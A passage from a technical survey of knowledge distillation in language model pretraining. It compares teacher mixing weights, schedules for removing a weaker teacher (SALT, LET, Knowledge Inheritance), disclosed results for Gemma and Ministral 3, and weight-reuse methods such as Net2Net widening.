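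It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Goyal and colleagues compared keeping 128, 256 or 1,024 entries with keeping the full distribution, and no option was consistently best on benchmarks. Even training on a single token sampled from the teacher beat ordinary pretraining, perhaps because the teacher filters out odd tokens in the corpus. Busbridge and colleagues measured a loss penalty for keeping only the top 128 entries, which is compatible with the benchmark results if benchmarks are insensitive to rare tokens. Mixing in the corpus signal probably removed most of that penalty because the corpus contains rare tokens in their true proportions.

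Sampling can save compute in the student too. Ordinary distillation sends a correction for every vocabulary item back through the student's output layer during the backward pass. Zhang and Li instead sample eight pairs of tokens at each position and correct only those. Each pair has one token to which the student gives too much probability and one to which it gives too little. On average, the sampled correction equals the full one. Training took 10 to 16% less time, and average benchmark scores stayed within 0.2 points of full distillation. They tested this on only 80 million tokens and with students that had already finished pretraining, so the saving may not carry over to a run of trillions of tokens.

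### Extending the context

Long passages take a lot of compute to train on, so developers usually leave them until last. Google pretrained Gemma 3 on sequences of 32,000 tokens and extended the three larger models to 128,000 at the end. Mistral extended its Ministral 3 models from 16,384 tokens to 262,144 and used the same teacher for both stages. A predecessor with a shorter context than its successor may not give reliable probabilities for tokens late in a long document. In that case, the developer would have to finish the long-sequence stage on the corpus alone.

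### What the developers of released models disclose

| Family | Distilled models | Teacher | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2 and 9 billion parameters | A larger model, apparently the 27-billion Gemma 2 for the 9-billion student | 2 and 8 trillion |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Not named in the account of pretraining | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | 1 to 3 trillion each |

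*Gemma 2* (2024) contains the clearest comparison with training from scratch. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without a teacher and 67.7 with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. In a second test, using the same teacher lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 for a student with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 for one with 400 million and from 17 to 15 for one with 1 billion. The gain did not shrink as the student grew, at least over this small range of sizes.

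Both tests held the student's amount of text constant, but not the compute. By the overhead formula, a live 7-billion-parameter teacher adds 117% to the compute of a 2-billion-parameter student. The same total compute could train the student without a teacher on more than twice as many tokens. However, Google's stated aim was to imitate the effect of having more text than was available, not to save training time. It trained the small models on more than 50 times the number of tokens that would make the best use of their training compute.

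*Gemma 2* also cites the improvement of its 2-billion-parameter model over the first Gemma as confirmation that distillation works. This is weaker evidence because the architecture changed as well. Any comparison of Gemma 3 with Gemma 2 has the same problem.

Goyal and colleagues, working at Meta, report that the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 learned from the base version of a larger model, meaning the model after pretraining but before further training to follow instructions. They also report that Llama 4 Maverick learned from Llama 4 Behemoth, which they cite as an example of a model too costly to deploy widely. They expect more of the largest models to serve only as teachers. They point out that the teachers for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 had typically been trained on far more data than the students, so part of the students' gain may come from text the students were not trained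 on.

Newer reports do not necessarily disclose more. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters but gives no training token counts, according to the data-labelling company Kili Technology. Without them, outsiders cannot estimate the compute.

In nearly all of these cases, the developer was compressing a larger model into a smaller one. Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model from scratch, and only the smaller ones had a teacher. Maverick and Behemoth belong to the same generation, so Meta still had to train Behemoth, the stronger model. The largest Gemma 3 model may be an exception. It had a teacher, but nobody outside Google knows which one, so outsiders can't tell whether the student was stronger. These models show that developers can run logit distillation over trillions of tokens, but not that an older, weaker model can speed up the pretraining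 of a new flagship.

### Ministral 3

The fullest public account comes from Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*. Mistral already owned Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, and wanted models with 14, 8 and 3 billion. The procedure, which they call Cascade Distillation, combines pruning with a teacher:

1. Prune the 24-billion-parameter parent to 14 billion by removing its least important layers and narrowing those that remain.
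2. Train the pruned model to match the parent's probabilities, with a context of 16,384 tokens.
3. Make two copies of the result. Train one on long passages, still with the parent as teacher, to get the finished 14-billion-parameter model.
4. Prune the other copy to 8 billion and repeat, then do the same for 3 billion.

The sequence of models goes through the training data only once, so each smaller model continues where a larger one left off. The table compares the finished models with the parent before any of them were trained to follow instructions.

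| Benchmark | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

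The 14-billion-parameter model keeps most of its parent's ability at less than 60% of the size. Factual recall declines steadily as the models shrink, and performance on math problems with images declines faster. On MATH, though, all three students score higher than the parent, even the smallest by more than 4 points.

The MATH scores do not prove that students outperform their teacher. The description of the procedure names the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 as parent and teacher, but in a separate test, a post-trained version, further trained to follow instructions, was a better teacher. If Mistral used that version for the final models, the parent in the table is a different version from the one that taught them. New training data could also explain the gain.

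That separate test used a 3-billion-parameter student. The post-trained teacher helped a lot with mathematics and code, slightly with images, and hardly at all with factual knowledge. Goyal and colleagues had found much the same with 1-billion-parameter students and three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama as teachers. The best teacher was the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, and its student did better even on general language benchmarks. This surprised them because post-trained models give less varied answers and have moved away from plain text prediction. The finding is convenient for developers, since the finished predecessor is usually a post-trained model.

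In another test, a 14-billion-parameter student did better with Mistral Small 3.1 as its teacher than with the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, even though the comparison ignored the larger teacher's extra compute. (In the later instruction-following stage, the stronger teacher was better.) The researchers take the first result as another instance of the capacity gap. A simpler explanation may be that the student had started from Mistral Small's weights. Its predictions were therefore already close to that teacher's, whereas matching Mistral Medium would have meant unlearning some of them. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* suggests that findings in favour of smaller teachers often come from settings in which a worse teacher happens to keep the student from overfitting, and that this outweighs the benefit of better predictions.

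*Ministral 3* reports that training its models took a fraction of the compute that pretraining from scratch would have taken. The evidence is a comparison with other companies' models. Alibaba's Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its 14-billion-parameter version scores about the same overall as the Ministral model of that size, slightly higher on three of five benchmarks and clearly lower on the other two. If the 14-billion-parameter Ministral used the full 3 trillion tokens, its training took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, plus 1.4 × 10²³ for the teacher. Qwen's took 3.0 × 10²⁴, about 7.6 times the total for Ministral and its teacher.

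This is a large saving, but it isn't a speed-up factor in the sense used so far, because the two companies used different data and Mistral did not train a comparison model from scratch. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the teacher's probabilities and how much from the inherited weights. The total leaves out the training of the parent, which Mistral already had, and the 14-billion-parameter model only roughly matches the parent's performance.

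### How much weight to give the teacher

Developers disagree about the mixing weight. In *Ministral 3*, training on the teacher's probabilities alone beat every mixture tried, though the paper doesn't report by how much. *Gemma 2* also uses a teacher-only loss. Busbridge and colleagues found little difference between teacher-only training and the best mixture, except with weak teachers. Lu and Liu prefer a mixture, and their teacher models are often weaker than the students.

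A small calculation suggests how all of them could be right. Suppose "dock" truly follows the boat phrase with probability p = 0.30, the teacher puts it at 0.35, and the phrase appears n times in the corpus. The teacher's error b is 0.05 and stays the same however often the phrase appears. The corpus is right on average, but a small number of examples gives a noisy estimate, with a variance of v = p(1 − p)/n. If the student ends up at a weighted average of the two, its expected squared error is

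α² · b² + (1 − α)² · v

and the best mixing weight is α = v / (v + b²). With 10 appearances this is 0.89, with 84 it is 0.5, and with 1,000 it is 0.08. If the teacher's error were twice as large, the best weight at 10 appearances would fall to 0.68.

Real networks also learn from similar phrases, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern should carry over. The teacher should get more weight when it is better and when the run is shorter. Mistral's teacher was larger than its students, and the runs were short by current standards, so one would expect teacher-only training to work best. Starting from the parent's parameters probably helped too. A successor has a weaker teacher and a long run, so the best weight should be lower and should fall as training goes on. Gemma 2 fits this pattern less well because its runs were very long for the size of the models, and Google published no comparison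 of mixing weights to show whether a mixture would have done better.

Storing only the most likely tokens is another reason to mix in the corpus signal.

The best mixing weight also depends on the goal. Goyal and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter students on 125 billion tokens, with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 on the teacher's probabilities, then trained them further on reasoning problems. The student with the higher weight was less likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, because it had learned a wider range of plausible continuations from the teacher. This could help a model that will later go through reinforcement learning, which needs some correct answers to reward.

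One mixing weight may not suit every token. When only one continuation is possible, as with "2 + 3 =", the corpus already gives the perfect target, and an imperfect teacher can only make it less accurate. Copying a name from earlier in a document is similar. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, a distilled student trained on the same trillion tokens as its teacher did worse than an ordinary model at finding facts in long documents and at answering from a passage that contradicted common knowledge. Removing the teacher's part of the loss for the 15% of tokens on which the teacher was most certain closed part of the gap on both tasks without hurting standard benchmarks. Raising the share to 30% didn't improve these tasks further and lowered scores on the standard benchmarks.

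### Do the hidden layers add anything?

The teacher's hidden layers contain information that its final probabilities leave out, so it seems natural to train the student on both. Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two ways of doing this, using a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher and students trained on up to 168 billion tokens of C4. The first added a loss term throughout training that compared the student's middle layer with the teacher's. The second used the first 1 to 5% of the compute to train only the lower half of the student to reproduce the teacher's middle layer, then switched to logit distillation. All methods had the same compute budget, excluding the teacher's compute, and the table gives the lowest loss each one reached.

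| Training method | Student with 123 million parameters | Student with 735 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Logit distillation | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Logits and middle layer together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Middle layer first, then logits | 3.000 | 2.607 |

Logit distillation accounts for almost all of the improvement. Starting with the middle layer lowered the loss at every combination of settings tested, but it helped mostly where logit distillation was working badly, and benchmark scores showed no consistent gain. The middle layer also takes a lot of space to store, because a developer can't keep only its largest entries. At 2 bytes per number, it takes 5,120 bytes per token, eight times as much as 128 stored probabilities at 5 bytes each.

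Many earlier studies had reported gains from matching hidden layers. Guigon and colleagues suggest that most of those studies compared methods at equal token counts rather than equal compute, and that researchers rarely tuned the ordinary distillation baseline as carefully as their own method. Most also used other kinds of network or later stages of training. The new study has limits too, since it matched only one layer and lacked the budget for repeated runs to measure random variation.

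Its teacher was also between 5 and 28 times the size of its students. Zhao and colleagues did report faster training, but they used a small model's hidden layers to guide a larger model. Guigon and colleagues think their small gain may come from a better starting point for the rest of training. A successor that will outgrow its teacher needs little more from the teacher than this better starting point.

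## When the predecessor is smaller or weaker than the successor

A successor starts far behind its predecessor and finishes ahead of it, so the developer has to limit the predecessor's influence as a teacher. Researchers have tried removing the teacher partway through training, and they have also tried giving it a small share of the loss throughout.

### Why a weaker teacher can help

In the boat example, the teacher deserved more weight when the phrase was rare, because a few examples give a noisy estimate while the teacher's error stays the same. Rawat and colleagues extend this argument to a whole language model by proving an upper limit on a distilled student's loss on new text. Leaving out one small term, the limit is

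loss on new text ≤ training loss + √[(2V / N) · ln(K / δ)] + 4 · M · α · d

Here N is the number of training passages, α is the mixing weight, and V measures how much the student's loss depends on which tokens happened to come next. The average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones is d, and M is the largest possible penalty for one token. (K is the number of different networks that training could produce, and δ is the chance that the limit fails.)

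The square root is the variance term. It shrinks as the student sees more text and as α rises, because the teacher's probabilities don't depend on which token the corpus happened to contain. For the last token of a passage, the variance falls by a factor of (1 − α)², so a mixing weight of two thirds reduces it to a ninth. (The paper prints this factor as 1 − α, but the square follows from its previous line.) The final term is the bias, which grows with α and does not depend on N. A teacher can therefore lower the total when there is little text, but any imperfect teacher raises it once there is enough. These are upper limits, possibly far above the real losses, so they help explain why the method could work but can't be used to decide when to stop.

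A small teacher also predicts some text almost perfectly and other text badly. Ideally the student would imitate it only on the easy text. Earlier work found that neural networks learn easy patterns first, so Rawat and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher early in training and then stop. The student should then pick up mostly the easy part, without anyone having to sort the text.

They tested this by dividing benchmark questions into thirds according to how well the teacher did on them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

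| Model | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary training, 36,000 steps | 63 | 11 | 8 |
| With teacher, 36,000 steps | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| Ordinary training, 208,000 steps | 80 | 28 | 22 |
| Teacher for the first 36,000 of 208,000 steps | 81 | 27 | 23 |
| Teacher for all 208,000 steps | 79 | 14 | 11 |

After 36,000 steps, the student with a teacher was ahead of the student without one only on questions the teacher could answer. Using the teacher for the whole run roughly halved the number of other questions the student got right. Removing the teacher early avoided this damage but left almost no lasting benefit on this test.

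In Lu and Liu's experiments, distillation helped most on hard tokens. This seems to be the opposite finding only because they defined difficulty by how uncertain an ordinary student was, not by how badly the teacher did. Perplexity improved by at most about 1% on the most predictable tokens and by 4 to 12% on the least predictable. The variance argument implies this pattern, because when many continuations are plausible, the single token in the corpus is a poor guide to their probabilities, and a teacher's predictions can add the most information.

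They also checked whether the teacher and an ordinary student each ranked the correct token among their ten most likely predictions. Distillation improved perplexity by 30 to 40% on the tokens that only the teacher had in its top ten, and worsened it by 55 to 65% on those that only the ordinary student had. Both figures probably exaggerate the teacher's effect, because almost any second model would do better on tokens the first got wrong and worse on tokens it got right. The comparison needs a second ordinary student as a baseline.

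### Three schedules for removing the teacher

Qin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models*, reduce the mixing weight from the very first step. At step t of a run with T steps, the weight is

α_t = max(1 − c · t / T, 0)

The student first learns only from the teacher, and from step T/c onwards it learns only from the corpus. In the main experiment, training ran for 125,000 steps and the teacher's influence ended at step 40,000, so c was about 3.1 and the weight at step 20,000 was 0.5. The teacher had 125 million parameters and the student had 355 million. Both were RoBERTa models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

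At step 40,000, the student's perplexity was 4.28, against 4.60 for ordinary training. The ordinary run needed 55,000 steps to reach 4.28, so the saving was 27% with stored probabilities, or 19% with a live teacher. Both figures cover only the training needed to reach that perplexity, not the whole run. By the end, the perplexities were 3.41 and 3.58, and the student's lead in loss had narrowed from 0.072 to 0.049. The run went through a corpus of only 3.4 billion tokens almost 40 times, and a teacher's probabilities may help more with so little text than in a modern run.

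Qin and colleagues also tried a chain of three generations, with 125, 211 and 355 million parameters. The third model learned more from a second model that had been trained with a teacher than from one that had not. They reported faster convergence with ordinary next-token models of up to 1 billion parameters as well.

Rawat and colleagues' method is SALT, short for "small model aided large model training". It stops abruptly:

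1. Train a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters on 545 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text.
2. Train a student with 2.8 billion parameters on the same collection, with a mixing weight of 0.667 for the first 36,000 steps.
3. Drop the teacher and continue with the ordinary loss until step 208,000.

SALT also uses the equivalent of a temperature of 4, which turns the 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 of the boat example into 0.35, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.13. It flattens only the teacher's probabilities, so the student learns probabilities that are too even. At step 36,000, the student predicted 57.2% of tokens correctly, against 56.7% for ordinary training, but its loss was much worse (2.160 against 2.011). A developer watching only the loss would have concluded that the teacher was hurting the student. The later phase of ordinary training corrects the student's probabilities.

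A variant of SALT also uses the teacher to choose the text for the first phase. An early checkpoint of the teacher scores each passage by its median loss per token, with the loss set to zero for any token outside the checkpoint's ten most likely predictions. The first phase uses the passages with the highest scores, which are difficult but still learnable. The final loss was 1.857, compared with 1.863 for standard SALT and 1.868 for ordinary training.

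Late-to-Early Training, or LET, uses the teacher's internal representations. Zhao and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Pass each batch of text through both models.
2. Take the output of the teacher's last layer and of the student's third layer. If the two lists of numbers differ in length, shrink the student's list by interpolation.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
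4. Subtract λ times this similarity from the ordinary loss. The weight λ starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero at step 1,500.
5. Continue with ordinary training.

Each step covers about 2.6 million tokens, so the teacher is used for the first 4 billion of about 20 billion tokens. In trials with other pairs of layers, aligning the student's third layer worked better than aligning its first or fifth. Aligning the student's middle or last layer made perplexity rise when the teacher's influence ended, probably because fewer layers came after the aligned one to improve on what it had copied.

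### Does SALT save 28% of the time?

Rawat and colleagues put SALT's saving at about 28%, because the assisted student passed the ordinary model's final benchmark average at step 146,000.

The assisted student led by 0.54 points on the average of 28 tests, and 0.52 of those points came from LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The assisted student scored 50.7 on it at step 146,000, while the ordinary model finished at 36.2. On the other 27 tests, the assisted student averaged 47.75 and the ordinary model 47.73. The assisted student had therefore still caught up, but its lead was smaller than the effect of a single question in one of the smaller tests. CommitmentBank, for example, has 56 questions, so one more correct answer adds 0.06 to the 28-test average.

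The number of steps saved is also uncertain because the benchmark average changed so little late in training. The assisted student gained only 0.08 points between steps 146,000 and 208,000. The published tables don't include the ordinary model's score at step 146,000, but if its average was equally flat, it too may have been close to its final score by then. On the other hand, the assisted model was still partway through a longer run at that step, and its learning rate had not finished falling. A run planned to end at 146,000 steps would probably have scored better. Judging by the gap in final loss, the benefit was much smaller, equivalent to perhaps 5 to 10% more compute.

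There is better evidence that SALT improves the finished model. Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned the assisted model and the ordinary one on six further tasks, using settings they had chosen for the ordinary one, and the assisted model did better on all six. It scored 34.9 on grade-school maths problems, compared with 31.8 for the ordinary model, and 67.0 compared with 63.7 on one test of logical inference. Both training runs were the same length, so these gains don't show how many steps a developer could cut.

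Keeping the teacher for the whole run clearly hurt the student. Its benchmark average was 44.4, almost 3 points below ordinary training. Its loss of 2.071 was even worse than the teacher's 1.951, though the flattened targets probably explain much of that gap. The student's predictions were correct 58.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the teacher and 59.0% for the same student trained without a teacher.

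### How weak were LET's teachers?

LET's results look stronger. With a teacher a tenth of its size, a student with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 43.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.6 for a model trained the ordinary way. The student passed that model's final score in less than 67% of the steps. Because the teacher is used for only part of the run, the full run took only 1.5% longer, so the speedup of up to 1.6 times that Zhao and colleagues report would be about 1.56 times when measured in time.

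More than half of the two-point gain comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. About 62% of its answers are "yes", so a model that always answered yes would have beaten every model in the comparison, and a higher score may only mean that a model answers yes more often. Without BoolQ, the 1.4-billion-parameter student still beats the finished ordinary model by 0.6 points after 67% of the steps. The 7-billion-parameter student averages 42.2 at that stage, just below the finished ordinary model's 42.3, but leads by 1.9 points at the end of training. LET also lowered perplexity on held-out text from the Pile with each of three small teachers, which is better evidence of faster learning.

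The teachers were small but had received far more training than the students. Both teachers were SmolLM2 models from Hugging Face, which trained the 135-million-parameter version on about 2 trillion tokens and the 1.7-billion-parameter version on about 11 trillion. The table compares the training compute of teachers and students, using the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Teacher's compute divided by student's |
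|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Inheritance | 125 million parameters, 131 billion tokens | 355 million, 131 billion | 0.35 |
| SALT | 1.5 billion, 545 billion | 2.8 billion, 545 billion | 0.54 |
| LET, smaller student | 135 million, 2 trillion | 1.4 billion, 20 billion | About 10 |
| LET, larger student | 1.7 billion, 11 trillion | 7 billion, 20 billion | About 130 |
| Lu and Liu, largest difference in size | 0.7 billion, 50 billion | 8 billion, 50 billion | 0.09 |

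A teacher can use more compute than its student and still be the weaker model, because a very small network gains little from so many tokens. The scaling law from Busbridge and colleagues describes a different corpus, so it gives only rough estimates here. By that law, the 135-million-parameter teacher would have a loss of about 2.49, and its student would finish at about 2.34. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher would have a loss of about 2.03, much lower than the 2.21 its 7-billion-parameter student would reach on 20 billion tokens. In the experiment with the larger student, therefore, a strong small model helped a large one through a very short run. A successor normally gets more compute than its predecessor, so this result is weak evidence about how much a predecessor would help.

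The tests with older teachers are more relevant. Zhao and colleagues also report faster learning with OPT-125M and Pythia-160M as teachers. OPT-125M was trained on about 180 billion tokens, using roughly 0.8 times the student's compute, and Pythia-160M on about 300 billion, using roughly 1.7 times. With GPT-2, from 2019, LET made the student worse, lowering its average score from 41.6 to 40.7 with the small version and to 41.1 with the medium version. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the quality of GPT-2's training data, which ends in 2017. They did not isolate the cause, but the result shows that using an old model as a teacher can be worse than using none, even early in training.

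LET scored higher than SALT at both sizes, but this comparison is weaker because SALT was not tuned for the setup used, which had a different training objective from SALT's original setup.

### Keeping the teacher for the whole run

Lu and Liu keep the teacher throughout training. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8 billion parameters, each on between 10 and 300 billion tokens. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tried each teacher at six mixing weights from 0.2 to 1 and compared the results with ordinary training on perplexity on FineWeb-Edu, perplexity on 11 other collections of text, and accuracy on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage improvement for some of the teachers.

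| Teacher | FineWeb-Edu | Other text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | +3.3 | +7.6 | +4.3 |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | +3.2 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| 8 billion, 100 billion | +4.2 | +8.9 | +3.2 |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | +4.0 | +7.2 | +2.8 |

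The third teacher has the same size and training as the student and differs only in its random seed. It still helps on all three measures. The variance argument can explain this, since the two models' random errors are partly independent.

These gains are small when converted to compute. Doubling an ordinary model's training tokens from 50 to 100 billion improves its perplexity on FineWeb-Edu by about 7%. On that basis, the same-size teacher improves FineWeb-Edu perplexity as much as training on about 9% more tokens would, and improves the other two measures as much as just under 25% more tokens would. But running the teacher adds 33% to the compute, so by this rough calculation, using that compute to train on more tokens would help more on all three measures, unless the developer has stored the teacher's probabilities.

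With very strong teachers, the gains level off or reverse, which is another case of the capacity gap. The student's benchmark gain peaked when the 8-billion-parameter teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and fell as that teacher trained further.

A second set of experiments more closely resembles using a predecessor to train its successor. Teachers and students all trained on 50 billion tokens, so the smaller model was always the weaker one. These are the results for the largest student, which had 8 billion parameters.

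| Teacher's size | FineWeb-Edu | Other text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | −3.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| 1.7 billion | −1.9 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| 3.8 billion | −0.6 | +4.8 | +1.8 |
| 8 billion | +0.8 | +7.1 | +3.1 |

Every smaller teacher made the student worse at predicting the kind of text it was training on, while most of the other scores improved. For FineWeb-Edu, the best mixing weight with each of these smaller teachers was 0.2, the lowest tried. Even 0.2 was too high for a teacher used until the end of training, since a weight of zero would have left that score unchanged.

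The results in both tables somewhat overstate the gains because Lu and Liu used the test scores to pick the best mixing weight separately for each measure. A developer has to choose one weight. For example, a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens gave a 0.9% gain on FineWeb-Edu at a weight of 0.2 and a 4.4% gain on other text at a weight of 0.6. At 0.6, the result on FineWeb-Edu was 0.3% worse than with no teacher. When Lu and Liu repeated the analysis with a single weight for each teacher, the general pattern was the same.

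A longer run reduced the benefit on familiar text. In some experiments repeated with 300 billion tokens for both models and a weight of 0.2, the same-size teacher's gain on FineWeb-Edu fell from 1.0% to 0.2%, while its gain on other text fell only from 3.0% to 2.8%. The variance argument predicts the drop on FineWeb-Edu but doesn't explain why the gain on other text lasted.

### When to stop

A reasonable rule is to remove the teacher at about the point where the student catches up. In the Knowledge Inheritance experiment, when the teacher's influence ended, the student's perplexity was 4.28 and the teacher's was 4.18. SALT stopped using the teacher when the student was predicting 57.2% of tokens correctly and the teacher 57.7%. For LET's smaller student, the scaling law puts the catch-up point at roughly 6 billion tokens, and the teacher's influence ended at 4 billion. A developer can apply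 the rule during a run by measuring both models on the same held-out text. If the recipe flattens the teacher's probabilities, the developer should compare the models' shares of correct predictions, because the student's loss will be misleading.

The exact step may not matter much. Rawat and colleagues tried several stopping points for SALT.

| Steps with the teacher | Average of 28 benchmarks | Average without LAMBADA |
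|---|---|---|
| None | 47.32 | 47.73 |
| 20,000 | 47.40 | 47.50 |
| 36,000 | 47.94 | 47.93 |
| 60,000 | 47.99 | 47.79 |
| All 208,000 | 44.39 | 44.88 |

Without LAMBADA, the first four rows differ by less than half a point and show no clear trend. Keeping the teacher to the end is the only choice that makes a large difference. Zhao and colleagues compared dropping the teacher after 1,500 steps and after 3,000. The 3,000-step run was ahead after about 5 billion tokens, but the 1,500-step run gave the better final model. A developer who is unsure should therefore drop the teacher early, which also saves compute.

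It is less clear whether distillation should stop abruptly or gradually. Qin and colleagues found that perplexity rose after an abrupt stop, and that training converged fastest when the teacher's weight in the loss fell steadily from the first step. In SALT, an abrupt stop gave a better benchmark average than reducing the teacher's weight linearly over the last 4,000 steps of distillation (47.94 against 47.11), but two benchmarks, LAMBADA and CommitmentBank, account for 0.60 of that 0.83-point difference. A gradual reduction seems safer because it avoids the jump in perplexity.

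The rule also implies a limit on how much training an early teacher can save. If the teacher only brings the successor to the predecessor's level sooner, it cannot save more training than the successor would have needed to get there alone. By the same scaling law, a 10-billion-parameter successor training on 2 trillion tokens would need about 400 billion of them, or 20% of the run, to match a 5-billion-parameter predecessor that also trained on 2 trillion. If the predecessor had used only a tenth of the successor's compute (say, 3 billion parameters and 670 billion tokens), the successor would match it after about 100 billion tokens, or 5% of the run. A bigger jump between generations therefore leaves less training to save, which fits the Gopher report's finding that distillation helped larger students for a shorter time.

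### How much weight to give a weak teacher

The best weight depends on how long the teacher will be used. Knowledge Inheritance starts at 1 and SALT uses two thirds, but Lu and Liu found that when a weak teacher is used throughout training, 0.2 was usually best and sometimes already too high. Their training curves suggest why these values differ. A higher weight made the loss fall faster at first with every teacher, including the weakest, but with weak teachers the runs with high weights later fell behind.

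When the 1.7-billion-parameter student learned only from its same-size teacher for the whole run, its perplexity on FineWeb-Edu was 5.9% worse than with no teacher. With the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, it was 21.8% worse. A high weight on the teacher's predictions is therefore safe only if the developer is sure to reduce it in time.

LET's weight of 0.1 is not comparable with these mixing weights because it multiplies a similarity instead of a share of the loss. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 3. Every value above 0.1 did worse than 0.1, while 0.01 still beat ordinary training, but by less.

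### Which measure to trust

Benchmark averages are too noisy to settle most of these questions. Lu and Liu trained the 3.8-billion-parameter model twice on 50 billion tokens with different random seeds, once as a teacher and once as a baseline. The two runs averaged 42.9% and 42.2% on the benchmarks, a relative difference of 1.7%. None of their 0.7-billion-parameter teachers improved the main student's benchmark accuracy by that much.

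Individual tests can be misleading too. Rawat and colleagues report that SALT worked better with a teacher trained about 2.4 times as long, which raised the average score from 47.94 to 48.70. Of that 0.76-point gain, 0.70 comes from one test, CommitmentBank, where the results differed by 11 questions. A better teacher may well help, but this experiment is hardly evidence for it.

Perplexity on other text is less noisy, but it depends on which text is chosen. For the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, the average gain of 1.6% came mostly from four of the 11 collections, two of mathematics and two of computer code. On Wikipedia, general web pages, news and legal cases, the change was between −0.3 and +0.5%. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, so these models were trained on relatively little code. A frontier successor will train on a lot of code and mathematics,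 so the FineWeb-Edu column may be the better guide for it.

A planner should rely mainly on loss on held-out text from the successor's own training mix, with separate figures for prose, code and mathematics. Runs with and without the teacher should be compared at the end of a complete trial, well after the teacher has been removed, because the early lead shrinks and flattened targets distort the loss while the teacher is in use. The trial should also match the planned gap in compute between the two generations, since a smaller gap would make the teacher look more useful than it will be. Repeating the baseline run with a different seed would show how much of any gain could be chance.

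## Starting from the predecessor's weights

At best, a teacher used early in training brings the successor to the predecessor's level sooner. Copying the predecessor's weights can start the successor at that level, with no teacher to run during training, but the two networks must have nearly the same design. The developer can train the old network further, widen its layers, add layers, or turn it into a mixture of experts.

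A developer can also prune the old model into a smaller one and train it further to recover lost performance. Nvidia's Minitron models and Ministral 3 began this way. Because pruning shrinks the model, it does little to help train a flagship that must be larger than its predecessor.

### Training the old network further

Continued pretraining trains the predecessor on new text without changing its architecture. The main decision is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The rate usually falls near the end of pretraining, often to a tenth of its peak. Updates that small change the model too little on new text, so the developer has to raise the rate again, and the loss climbs for a while before it falls. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) tried both keeping the rate low and raising it on a 100-million-parameter model, and keeping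 it low gave a worse final loss. A developer can avoid most of the problem by restarting from a checkpoint saved before the rate came down.

The predecessor's training counts only partly toward the successor's. For a model that moved from web text to code, a formula based only on the total number of tokens in the two runs fitted the final loss about 13 times worse than one in which a longer first run slows learning in the second. Continued pretraining also keeps the model at its old size, so it is more useful for a new small model than for a larger flagship.

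### Widening a network without changing its output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to enlarge a trained network so that it computes exactly what it did before. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

y = 3h₁ + 4h₂

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are 2 and 7, and the output is 6 + 28 = 34. To widen the layer, add a third unit h₃ with the same incoming weights as h₂, and split the outgoing weight of 4 equally between them:

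y = 3h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

The output is now 6 + 14 + 14, which is still 34. Because h₃ always equals h₂, the two networks produce the same output for every input.

The same equality causes trouble once training resumes. Suppose the next update should lower y, with a gradient of 1 on the output and a learning rate of 0.01. The outgoing weights of h₂ and h₃ both fall from 2 to 1.93, and each unit's incoming weights fall from 2 and 1 to 1.94 and 0.98. The two units stay identical after this and every later update, so the network has three hidden units but can represent only what two could. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copy, unless the training method already treats units differently at random.

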